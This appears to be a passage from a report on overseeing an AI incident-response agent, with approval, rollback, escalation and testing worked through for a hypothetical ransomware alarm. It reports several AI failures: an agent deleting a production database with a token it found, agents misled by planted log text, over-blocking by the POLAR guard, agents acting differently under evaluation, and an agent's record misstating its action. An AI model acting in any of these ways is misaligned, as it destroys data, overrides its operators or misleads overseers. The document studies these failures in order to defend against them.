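The evidence for these remedies is limited. Yu and colleagues didn't test theirs, and Mitchell and colleagues drew most of their list from research on other kinds of automation. Rotation could do harm if it replaces the one person who understands the file server with someone who doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the company measures. For example, if managers treat a low refusal rate as a failing, approvers can raise it by refusing good requests.

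### Whether approval is mostly a formality

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents wear down the abilities people need to oversee them. The agent produces more information than a person can follow, and the person gets less practice at the underlying work. When something unusual happens, the approver may no longer be able to recognise it. Mitchell and colleagues expect better explanations to help only partly, because tired people don't read them closely and convincing ones can increase misplaced trust.

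Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. A careful reviewer would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that approval is a formality. To show that, a study has to measure what people do with bad requests.

When researchers have measured how often people refuse unsafe actions, people have caught a substantial share. Volunteers in the approval-screen experiment refused 45% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 76% when the consequences were stated. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the overstepping ones and still allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Zhong and colleagues report damage, but in most of their cases that involved user review, the user had switched off the approval prompts, so these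 reports are less relevant than they seem.

These experiments were short, however, and bad requests were common in them, so they show how people perform when they are fairly fresh and have reason to expect trouble. Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly about what happens after months of routine approvals, and the only long-term data here, from Yu and colleagues, are consistent with that worry. A SOC approver probably performs worse than people did in the experiments, but nobody has measured how much worse.

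Software can catch some of the same mistakes without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks where an agent's data came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions or that it can't fully trace. In 120 runs with planted attacks, the monitor cut the number in which one agent did something harmful from 52 to 6. In 120 harmless runs, completed tasks fell from 104 to 100. People are more useful for questions these rules can't settle, such as whether the program at 02:10 is a colleague's maintenance job.

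Approval is therefore worth having for the file server, which someone can reconnect after a wrong decision. But it is too weak to be the only protection against an irreversible action. Even if approvers did as well as the volunteers who used the best screen, they would approve about 24 of every 100 mistaken wipes.

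## Preparing rollback and fallback before acting

Approvers will let some mistaken actions through, and the agent will take others under a standing approval. The company can repair many of these by rollback, which means restoring the state from before the action, but only if it has prepared beforehand. Where rollback is impossible, the company needs a fallback, such as a safer substitute or a way for people to keep working.

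For disabling the backup account, the preparation and the action would go like this:

1. Software saves the earlier state: whether the account is enabled, which groups it belongs to and which jobs run under it.
2. The software reads the saved record back to confirm that it is complete. If it isn't, the approver learns this before deciding.
3. The backup administrator has already written the undo step, which is to re-enable the account and run the missed backup.
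4. The company names someone who can carry out that step without the agent, using their own login. By the time anyone needs it, the agent may have crashed or been misled.
5. The tool disables the account.
6. Software checks whether the account now refuses logins, whether files have stopped changing, and whether any job besides the backup has failed.
7. Someone decides whether to keep the change or undo it.

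Saving an account's settings takes seconds, but copying a disk can take hours, so the software should save only what the action will change. Wiping the workstation requires a disk copy first, but isolating it doesn't, because isolation leaves the disk unchanged.

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a similar sequence in agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. The system saves a device's configuration before changing it, watches for new faults during a "bake-in period", and restores the old configuration automatically if the checks fail. Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without a person and that every automatic rollback finished in time. The paper doesn't give the number of rollbacks, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are. *Advancements in Cloud-Native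 Systems* (2026), a survey, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with few reports from live systems.

### When restoring the old state does damage

Other people may keep working after the agent acts, and a rollback can erase their work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having software edit a text file, sometimes adding a second edit to represent a colleague's later work. They then tried three ways to undo the first edit. For each combination, the result was the same across all four versions of the file.

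| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept |

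They found the same problem in Git, which records successive versions of files, and in SQLite, a small database. In Git, the undo command removed the latest saved change, so if a colleague had saved one after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's change from the current version history and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, the agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared before and after would have reported a perfect recovery. A guard that checked for later changes first, and postponed the undo when it found any, prevented both losses.

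In another test, the agent saved a change during a Git merge. The documented undo command restored the files but lost the markers recording that a merge was in progress. The registry had labelled the agent's action restorable.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often rollback fails in ordinary use. They also didn't test what happens when someone makes a change during the rollback.

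The same kind of loss could happen with the backup account. Suppose the agent disables the account at 02:16, and at 03:00 an administrator removes it from a group that gives it more power than it needs. If someone restores the whole saved record at 07:00, the account will be back in that group. The undo step should therefore change only the setting that the agent changed, and only if that setting is still as the agent left it. Otherwise a person should decide.

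Exact rollback is mainly useful after a false alarm. If the attack was real, restoring a full disk copy to the workstation would restore the ransomware, and re-enabling the backup account with its old password would let the attacker log in again. The disk copy is still useful as evidence and as a source of individual files, which someone should check before putting them on a clean machine.

### Compensation and the order of undoing

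Re-enabling the backup account doesn't run the backup that was missed, so the company has to compensate by running a new one at 07:00. The database paper *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as reversing a change's effects without undoing later work that relied on it. The result should be consistent, but it may differ from what would have existed without the change. For example, the 07:00 backup contains the files as they are at 07:00, including any that ransomware encrypted overnight.

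*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied compensation to long database jobs that kept other users waiting. The method split a job into smaller transactions, each complete in itself, so that other work could run between them. If the whole job couldn't finish, the database ran compensating transactions for the parts that had. This became known as the saga pattern, and AI researchers have since adapted it for agents. SagaLLM, for example, writes the compensating steps while planning the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure.

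Undoing containment steps in reverse order is useful because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the company isolates the workstation, disables the backup account, isolates the file server, and then learns that the alarm was false. Working in reverse, it reconnects the server, re-enables the account, runs the missed backup, and reconnects the workstation. If it started with the account, the backup would run while the server was still unreachable and fail again.

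If software isolates the workstation but fails to isolate the file server, it should leave the workstation isolated and tell someone, because partial containment is usually better than none. This differs from a saga, where a failed step causes the database to undo the steps before it, because leaving a job half-finished is usually worse than not doing it at all. A false alarm or unexpected harm is still a good reason to undo containment.

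The undo plan also has to work after a crash. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues say that many developers can write and test a saga, but few can make it handle a server crash correctly. They recommend software that durably records each step, so that it can resume after a crash and make sure the compensating steps run. The company should store the undo record before the action, somewhere other than the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent could isolate a machine and then crash, and nobody would know to reconnect it.

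### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services and reverses repairs that make things worse. It records the current state, runs up to 20 commands, and compares the severity of the problem before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of trouble counts. If severity ends no higher than it began, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the original state. The system rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with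 recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems using GPT-4o, now an old model. It solved only 3 when it could retry but not undo failed attempts, and 2 when it had a single attempt. Undoing failed repairs mattered because each one tended to leave the service harder to fix. STRATUS also solved 9 of a second set of 18 problems, but in 8 problems it relied on restarting programs, which worked only because the artificial faults disappeared after a restart.

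The paper proves that severity never ends higher than it started if the undo step restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact restoration is difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS can enforce this among its own agents, but an attacker could still change the file server while the company restores it.

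The severity formula would also need changing for containment, because containment deliberately makes a service less available. Isolating the file server would break service commitments and might raise new alerts, so the formula could lead STRATUS to reconnect a server that ransomware was still attacking. The company's check has to cover both whether the attack has slowed and whether services are running. A person should make the final decision for the file server.

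### Looking for an undo path before the call

STRATUS undoes actions that have already gone wrong. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. An expert writes a table of which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. Before each call that would change something, POLAR searches the table for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1, and the weakest step determines the score for the whole sequence. An exact inverse can score 1, compensation scores less according to what it fails to recover, and an irreversible action scores 0. POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

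Suppose re-enabling the backup account scores 1, and running a late backup scores 0.7 because the night's backup is missing. The sequence scores 0.7, so POLAR would block the agent from disabling the account, even during a real attack.

POLAR's test results suggest that this kind of overcaution is common. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Airline scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four of the six models. Shop scores fell for five of the six, with one model dropping from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want even though the agent can't reverse them. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR than without it.

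Finding undo paths may not explain the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, a version of POLAR that could find no undo path, and so blocked nearly every change, raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Task scores don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented, and Kang and colleagues never ran the undo sequences to see whether they worked.

A company can still require a written undo path before each containment action, because it helps to know when there isn't one. But it should send actions without an undo path to a person instead of blocking them automatically. It should also try each undo path on a spare account or machine, because the Git test showed that even a documented undo command can leave something behind.

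### Agents that clean up after themselves

An agent might notice and repair its own mistake before anyone else knows. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system called *AIR* for this. Each rule in AIR names a tool, a condition to check after the agent uses that tool, and a remedy. One rule checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and stops its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

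AIR was tested with GPT-5 on tasks designed to make agents cause harm. Agents doing simulated household tasks caused 143 incidents, and AIR detected all of them and repaired 134. Agents using a web browser caused 47 incidents, of which AIR detected 44 and repaired 43. Repairs took about 22 seconds on average in the household tasks and 26 seconds in the browser, much faster than waking someone to respond.

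Results on the coding tasks were less encouraging. In 18 of the 25 categories, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, Xiao and colleagues didn't measure repair because the harm was irreversible. AIR could only try to prevent the same mistake next time. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some of its remedies were impossible, such as "restore deleted file". A SOC agent could likewise write a convincing plan to undo a wipe by restoring a backup that doesn't exist.

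AIR also had an advantage that a SOC agent wouldn't have, because people wrote the rules for its main test from descriptions of the dangers in that test. The agent that causes an incident also judges whether one has occurred. If planted text has led the 02:10 agent to conclude that the file server is infected, it may not classify isolating the server as an incident. The agent can report problems and propose an undo step, but the independent check and the person named in the undo plan are still necessary.

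### Containment that lapses unless someone confirms it

Provisional containment takes effect at once but ends after a set time unless a person confirms it. It can protect the file server while the approver reads the preview. Suppose a short isolation at night costs 1,000 if the alarm is false, mostly because three people have files open. By the earlier estimates, it would prevent 10,000 of damage during the wait if the attack is real. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. The probability at 02:10 is almost exactly that, so the choice is close. At 30%, isolation would be clearly worthwhile. The company would first have to add provisional isolation of the server to the agent's allow list.

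The danger is that the timer may release a real attacker. The cost of doing so differs greatly between the two machines. At a 9% chance of attack, the earlier figures give these expected costs if nobody responds:

| Machine | Keep it isolated | Release it |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 364 | 3,600 |
| File server | 36,400 | 18,000 |

The workstation should stay isolated until someone clears it. Automatic release could make sense for the file server, but not after an arbitrary hour. The 36,400 figure is based on the isolation lasting into the working day, and little of that harm occurs before payroll reads from the server at 06:00. A timer that ends at 05:45 would give the company more than three hours to find someone who can decide.

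A quiet period during isolation is weak evidence that the attack is over, because isolation prevents the workstation and the server from reaching each other. An attacker who knows about the timer can also program the ransomware to wait. Before any automatic release, software should check for new signs of attack elsewhere and confirm that the backup account is still disabled. It can then restore access for a few machines before the rest, and isolate the server again if files start changing. The timer has to run outside the agent so that a crash or planted text can't alter it.

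### Keeping backups beyond the agent's reach

All these plans rely on saved copies, and an agent's credential may be able to delete those too. This was the danger in the PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file, where PocketOS had kept it for managing web domains. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting provider Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had the widest of Railway's access levels, covering everything in the customer's account.

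The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, said that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so the agent had deleted both, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered all the data and that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Railway's account is the better source for the outcome because Railway carried out the recovery, though it had a reason to play down the failure. Abdelwahab mentions separate off-site copies that Railway keeps for disasters but doesn't say whether the recovery used them. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore its recent data itself and had to wait for Railway.

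The ability to undo a deletion also depended on how someone requested it. Railway's website delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but a deletion sent by software took effect immediately. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and said that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. A company should therefore test undo by the same route its agent uses. A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. The agent deleted the PocketOS data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon.

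At 02:10, the company has to worry about the agent's credential and that of the backup account, which an attacker may control. If the backup account can delete old backups as well as write new ones, the attacker can destroy the old ones before encrypting the file server. At least one set of copies should be in a store where neither credential can change or delete anything. The company can check this by creating a worthless test backup there and trying to delete it with each credential, which should fail both times.

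### Fallbacks when nobody can undo the action

Sometimes a narrower action makes rollback less important. Instead of disabling the backup account, the company could block its logins from everywhere except the backup server. That would stop the suspicious use from the workstation while letting the nightly backup run. It's a good choice only if the attacker hasn't reached the backup server, so the backup administrator should check that server's recent logins first.

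If the administrator can't rule that out, the company can disable the account and run the backup under a new one with a different password. The new backup should go to a separate location without overwriting older copies, because some of tonight's files may already be encrypted and yesterday's copies could be the last good version.

The fallback for the proposed wipe is to leave the workstation isolated and preserve the evidence. Its user can work on a spare laptop in the morning, which removes most of the pressure to wipe quickly. If the disk is encrypted, the responder also needs to save its recovery key and use it to open the copy, because the copy is useless without the key.

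People may also have to work without a system for a while. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms, and customers were arriving to collect cars when the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. This was possible because those records were outside the deleted database. The invented company can similarly prepare for losing its file server by exporting the payroll file every evening to a place that the server and the backup account can't reach. If the server is still isolated at 06:00, the payroll team can work from that copy and enter any later changes by hand.

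## Escalating when the evidence is unclear or nobody answers

Approval and most fallbacks depend on somebody being available. At 02:12 the file server's administrator may be asleep with the phone on silent while files are still changing. Escalation means passing a decision to a named person, or to someone more senior, with the evidence and a deadline. The company has to decide beforehand what triggers escalation, who gets each request, and what the software does if nobody answers by the deadline.

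### What should trigger an escalation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating if the agent is too unlikely to succeed, if the action is irreversible, or if it would cost more than a set budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) adds cases where a rule prohibits the action or the agent can't tell whether the rules allow it. Both approaches depend partly on the agent recognising when it is unsure, which overconfident agents do badly. The policy engine should therefore also escalate on conditions that ordinary software can check.

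| Trigger | Example at the invented company |
|---|---|
| The evidence conflicts | The central log shows mass file changes, but a note on the workstation describes an authorised test |
| The target is unknown or critical | The asset register doesn't list the machine, or lists it as a login server |
| The agent has used up a quota | It proposes isolating a sixth workstation within an hour |
| An undo step has failed | The console can't reconnect a laptop that the agent isolated by mistake |
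| The action is outside what the agent may do alone | It proposes isolating the file server |
| The last action didn't help | Files keep changing after the agent has isolated the workstation |

Attackers sometimes create conflicting evidence on purpose. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* summarises a November 2026 briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Drawing on a session with more than 800 security leaders and specialists, the Alliance warns that attackers plant markers to make a defender's AI treat an intrusion as an authorised test. An analyst can find out whether a test was authorised by phoning whoever would have ordered it.

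The last trigger resembles a "circuit breaker" in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which hands an incident to a person when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. It also does this after repeated failed repairs or repeated refusals by the policy engine. A single proposed wipe needs no escalation, because the company has already forbidden it. If the agent proposes the wipe five more times, planted text may have misled it, and an analyst should review the incident.

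The agent can also escalate on its own. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent decline to act and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. If an agent often declines, it may lack the data it needs, or its rules may be unclear.

### What the request contains and who receives it

*Think Before You Act* recommends that an escalation message describe the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation and the agent's reasoning. Someone who has just woken up also needs to know what has already happened, how long they have, and what will happen if they don't answer. For the file server, the request could read:

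> **Isolate file server FS-02?** You have until 02:14 to accept this request and until 02:17 to decide. It came to you because the agent may not isolate servers without approval. The agent isolated the workstation at 02:11, but files on FS-02 are still changing. If nobody answers, software may make the shared files read-only, but it will not isolate the server. You can open the preview, approve, refuse, or pass the request to the deputy.

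The request should go through a channel that the attacker probably can't read, such as a phone app with a separate login. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), software saves the exact request, and the agent can do other work until the answer arrives. At 02:12, the agent could search for a change ticket that explains the program. In *Faramesh* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions, new information can also end the wait. For containment, a newly found ticket should go to the approver instead of cancelling the request, because an attacker might have written it.

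*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* advises naming who approves each action, who covers when that person is away, and who can undo a mistake. For the file server, the company could use this order:

1. the administrator who runs the server
2. that administrator's deputy
3. the incident lead on call, who runs the response to major attacks
4. the service owner, the manager who answers for the server

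Each person gets two minutes to accept the request and five minutes from receiving it to decide. If they miss either deadline, the software contacts the next person. The short first deadline matters because nobody can tell from an unanswered phone whether anyone is reading the preview.

The company could instead contact the deputy immediately. Suppose a real attack does 1,000 of damage a minute, so the earlier estimate of 10,000 represents a ten-minute wait. At a 9% chance of attack, a two-minute delay has an expected cost of 180, while waking another person costs 50. Contacting both at once is then cheaper if the administrator misses more than about 28% of calls. At a 30% chance of attack, that threshold falls to 8%.

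### How fast attackers move

Security companies often report "breakout time", how long an attacker takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. Badlani's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* cites CrowdStrike's 2026 report, which put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells detection and response, and its average can include only intrusions in which it could time both the first compromise and the move to another machine.

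*Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness*, published by Mondaq, describes another 2026 report, in which Unit 42, the incident response team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. In the fastest cases, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. That figure doesn't show how fast a typical attack is, because it covers only the fastest cases in a sample of serious incidents.

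Some attacks that use AI agents have been quicker. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a case from Microsoft in which an agent went from searching public code for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. In a case from Google, attackers took 15 minutes to get from a compromised account to deep system access. The SANS Institute (2026) mentions an AI-based attack, documented by the security company Sysdig, that gained administrator access in eight minutes. These are single cases, and Microsoft, Google and Sysdig all sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise fast attacks. The FBI, which sells no such products, described slower intrusions in an alert of 13 November. According to Fastly, attackers using ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool, gained privileged access in under three hours.

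Attacks will probably get faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated attacks without human direction within three to six months of November 2026. Google based its report on incident response data, its tracking of attackers, and what its own defences had detected.

The evidence on human response times is much weaker. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems estimates that deciding to take a live system offline "can still take an hour". SentinelOne, which sells automated response, says people respond more slowly on nights and weekends, but Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026) gives no figures. Canale's median of 28.7 minutes to contain an attack with human review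 came from a simulation.

A person can't answer within 27 seconds but can often answer within three hours, so these numbers don't show whether approval is too slow. Breakout time is also the wrong measure for the file server, because the attacker may already have reached it by 02:10. The company needs to know how fast the damage grows and, from its on-call records, how long its approvers take to answer at night.

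### The file server when nobody answers

The alarm by itself meant a 9% chance of attack. Suppose the backup account's unusual login raises this to 30%. The earlier cost formula, with the same error rates for approvers, gives these results for the file server:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ask, and get an answer after 10 minutes | 14,350 |
| Ask, and get an answer after 100 minutes | 38,650 |
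| Ask, and never get an answer | 60,050 |
| Isolate the server at once | 28,000 |

Asking someone costs less than isolating the server only if they answer within about an hour. If the damage grew by 5,000 a minute instead of 1,000, they would have to answer within 12 minutes. But at a 9% chance of attack, isolating the server still costs more than ignoring the alarm. The lack of an answer doesn't justify isolation by itself, because it doesn't make an attack more likely.

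One can reasonably argue that the 30% case justifies acting without approval, because full isolation would save an expected 32,000 compared with waiting for an answer that never comes, and someone can reconnect the server later. Fastly argues that approving each action separately can't keep up with attackers, and reports that the Cloud Security Alliance wants company boards to approve classes of containment action in advance. Fastly cites the FBI's figure of under three hours, but the cases that took minutes are better evidence, since three hours is plenty of time to reach someone by phone.

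The argument against this rule is that seven in ten of these isolations would hit a harmless program, and the company has only guessed the costs used to justify them. An attacker who wants the file server offline could also exploit the rule by triggering an alarm, flooding the approvers with requests, and waiting for the deadline to pass. The agent would then act without approval on the nights when people were least able to supervise it.

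The calculation is a good reason for the company to approve some response before the attack, but a poor reason to let an agent ignore an approval rule at 02:20. The server might go offline either way, but with advance approval, someone who understands the service has accepted the possible outage, limited it, and checked that staff can reverse it.

### What should happen by default

Published designs mostly withhold the action when nobody answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* suspends an escalated action until someone responds. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) cancels the action or keeps it on hold after a timeout. CHAP also lets an agent ask a question with a preset answer that applies if nobody replies. Its example is a customer who has two orders and mentions cancelling only one. A wrong guess there would do far less harm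 than isolating a busy server.

Defenders can also take a smaller step while analysts investigate. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks recommends reducing an account's privileges or requiring an extra login check instead of immediately isolating machines. Palo Alto Networks sells tools that do this, but the reasoning applies to other products too.

For the file server, the smaller step could be making the shared files read-only. People could still open them and payroll could still run at 06:00, but ransomware working through the shared folders couldn't encrypt them. Suppose this step costs 2,000 if the alarm is false, provided someone restores normal access before 08:00. If the attack is real, suppose the step prevents 150,000 of the 200,000 in damage. The rest comes from stolen data and other routes into the server. The table leaves out damage done before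 the deadline, which is the same for every default.

| Default when nobody answers | Expected cost at 9% | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18,000 | 60,000 |
| Make the shared files read-only | 6,320 | 16,400 |
| Isolate the server under a standing approval | 36,400 | 28,000 |

On these figures, read-only access is the cheapest default between about 1% and 43%. It mostly just delays an attacker, because one with administrator rights on the server could reverse it. Fastly reports that organisations that removed only part of an intrusion were compromised again within hours.

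### Standing approvals and Fuller's matrix

The security specialist Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is a table of actions that software may take at machine speed because someone has already approved them. Each action has to be small and easy to reverse. Its entry names the approver and documents how to undo it. Anything that doesn't qualify for the table still needs a person's decision. The invented company's version could have three entries:

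| Action | Limits | Approved by | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary workstation | At least a 3.4% chance of attack, and fewer than five isolations in the past hour | Head of security | The analyst on shift reconnects it |
| Let the backup account log in only from the backup server | Only after a missed deadline, and only if the central log shows no unusual login to that server | Backup administrator | The analyst restores the saved login setting |
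| Make the files on FS-02 read-only | Only after a missed deadline, only at night, and only while files are still changing in bulk | Service owner | The analyst restores write access |

The second and third entries take effect if nobody answers, under authority given by the people in the third column. Those people have agreed to specific limits and can withdraw that authority. Full isolation of the file server isn't in the table because it could stop 140 people from working.

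No standing approval should cover an irreversible action, because standing approvals are sometimes wrong and the company can accept that only when someone can repair the result. Silence doesn't show that anyone has judged the action safe. The approver may be asleep, the request may never have arrived, or the attacker may have blocked it. In rare cases a wipe can't wait, such as when a laptop with an unencrypted disk is stolen. For these cases, the company should have more people on call who can approve the wipe, and it should also encrypt its other laptops.

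### Whether stopping is the safe choice

In guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the six national cyber agencies advise organisations to make agents stop and escalate to human reviewers when a situation is uncertain. Burak Oktenli proposes something similar for military systems in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if authorisation hadn't arrived. Without the pause, an action could finish before anyone had a chance to stop it.

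Others object that the pause does harm. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, argues that human review can be a safeguard but also a disadvantage against an opponent who doesn't use it. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* says that the time defenders spend validating and escalating becomes a weakness when attacks run autonomously. Neither article measures the harm, and *Assume autonomy* still recommends keeping automated actions narrow and reversible.

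The objection is stronger for containment than for Oktenli's main example, a weapon strike. A weapon that doesn't fire usually leaves its target unharmed, but if the software does nothing during a ransomware attack, the attacker can keep encrypting files.

The agencies' advice still works if the agent stops and ordinary software puts the affected system into a safe state that people chose beforehand. The agencies themselves ask for fail-safe settings and for systems that keep partly working after a failure. For a workstation, isolation is a reasonable safe state because only one person depends on the machine. For the file server, read-only access at night is better than full access or none. A login server may have to stay connected, with only a narrow block that the company has already tested.

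### The full path for the 02:10 case

As the earlier estimates showed, disabling or restricting the backup account weakens the case for acting on the file server. Making the files read-only would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above about 12%, assuming it still prevents three-quarters of the remaining 20,000 in damage. The software should therefore deal with the account first and then reassess the server.

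The table shows what happens if nobody accepts either request.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:11 | The agent isolates the workstation under a standing approval. The policy engine blocks the wipe. |
| 02:12 | The backup administrator gets the request about the account, and the file-server administrator gets the one about the server. The analyst on shift gets copies and starts phoning. |
| 02:14 | Neither administrator has accepted, so the software contacts their deputies. |
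| 02:16 | The incident lead gets both requests. |
| 02:18 | The managers who answer for the two services get them. |
| 02:20 | The last deadline passes. If the central log shows no unusual login to the backup server, software restricts the account to that server. |
| 02:22 | Software checks the file server. If files are still changing in bulk, it makes them read-only. If not, it leaves the server alone. |
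| 02:27 | The original previews expire. Software sends new ones that list the steps taken, and the calls continue. |

If the log does show an unusual login to the backup server, the software skips restricting the account and checks the file server immediately. If files keep changing after both the workstation and the account are under control, that is also a new sign of attack, because a maintenance job on that workstation couldn't be causing the changes.

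An answer at any point ends this sequence for that action, once the policy engine has rechecked the facts. If the incident lead answers at 02:40, the new preview lets them keep the files read-only, isolate the server completely, or restore normal access. If nobody has decided by the end of the night shift, the analyst hands the open request to a named colleague. CHAP's handoff record suits this because it lists the current status, the next action and anything blocking that action, and the colleague has to accept the handoff before becoming responsible for the request.

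## Testing the arrangement and changing the agent's authority over time

The invented company now has thresholds, rules, approvers and undo plans for 02:10, but many of its numbers are guesses and nobody has tested the parts together. It can order the tests so that live systems are at risk only near the end. After that, it has to keep measuring the agent's performance, because this year's results may not hold once the attackers or the AI model change.

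### Replay and proposal-only trials

The company can start by replaying past incidents. It gives the agent only the records that existed when each alarm fired, then compares the agent's proposals with what turned out to be the right response. The company can't use the same incidents both to set its thresholds and to show that the thresholds work. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests AI systems on clinical cases, chose its thresholds on one set of cases, fixed them, and then scored each system on 375 other cases.

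Graders should score what the agent did, because its explanation may be better than its action. In a simulated incident from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an analyst agent correctly identified one machine as compromised and objected when the lead agent contained a different one, but the lead refused to change the target. The analyst's final record described the right machine in its text but still listed the wrong one as contained.

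A replayed log doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent isolates a machine three minutes into the replay, the later entries still show what happened without the isolation. A simulator avoids this problem. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four models through 40 simulated attacks each. The attacker moved step by step from a phishing email towards stealing data unless the agent contained the attack. The agent had 15 steps in which to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains or reset accounts.

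A faulty simulator can also make an agent look better than it is. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the simulated attacker wasn't working properly, and the researchers at first thought the defending agents were blocking it. They found the fault only by comparing those agents with one that did nothing. The company should include a do-nothing agent in its own tests to catch similar faults.

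The next step is a proposal-only trial on live alarms. The agent gets a read-only credential, and software stores its proposals where the analysts can't see them. The analysts handle each incident as usual, and after it closes, someone compares the agent's proposals with what the analysts did.

Hiding the proposals from the analysts keeps their judgement independent. The company should also count every proposal, including those that an approver would have refused or the policy engine would have blocked, to learn how often the agent would be wrong without reviewers. Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that if reviewers catch an agent's bad proposals, its clean record is evidence about the reviewers.

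### Planted cases and drills

A few months of live alarms may include no ransomware, so the company has to plant the cases that worry it most. These should include harmless jobs that look like attacks and attacks with instructions hidden in the logs.

The planted text has to be convincing. In Barnes's simulator, crude commands to ignore the rules influenced the models' actions in 0% to 7% of cases, while text written to fit the situation did so in 15% to 25%. The models were also less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source, so a crude test can make an agent look more restrained than it is. The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate also says that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

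On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. The company could plant a fake credential labelled as able to wipe workstations and investigate any attempt to use it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate very capable agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices can also apply to companies that deploy them.

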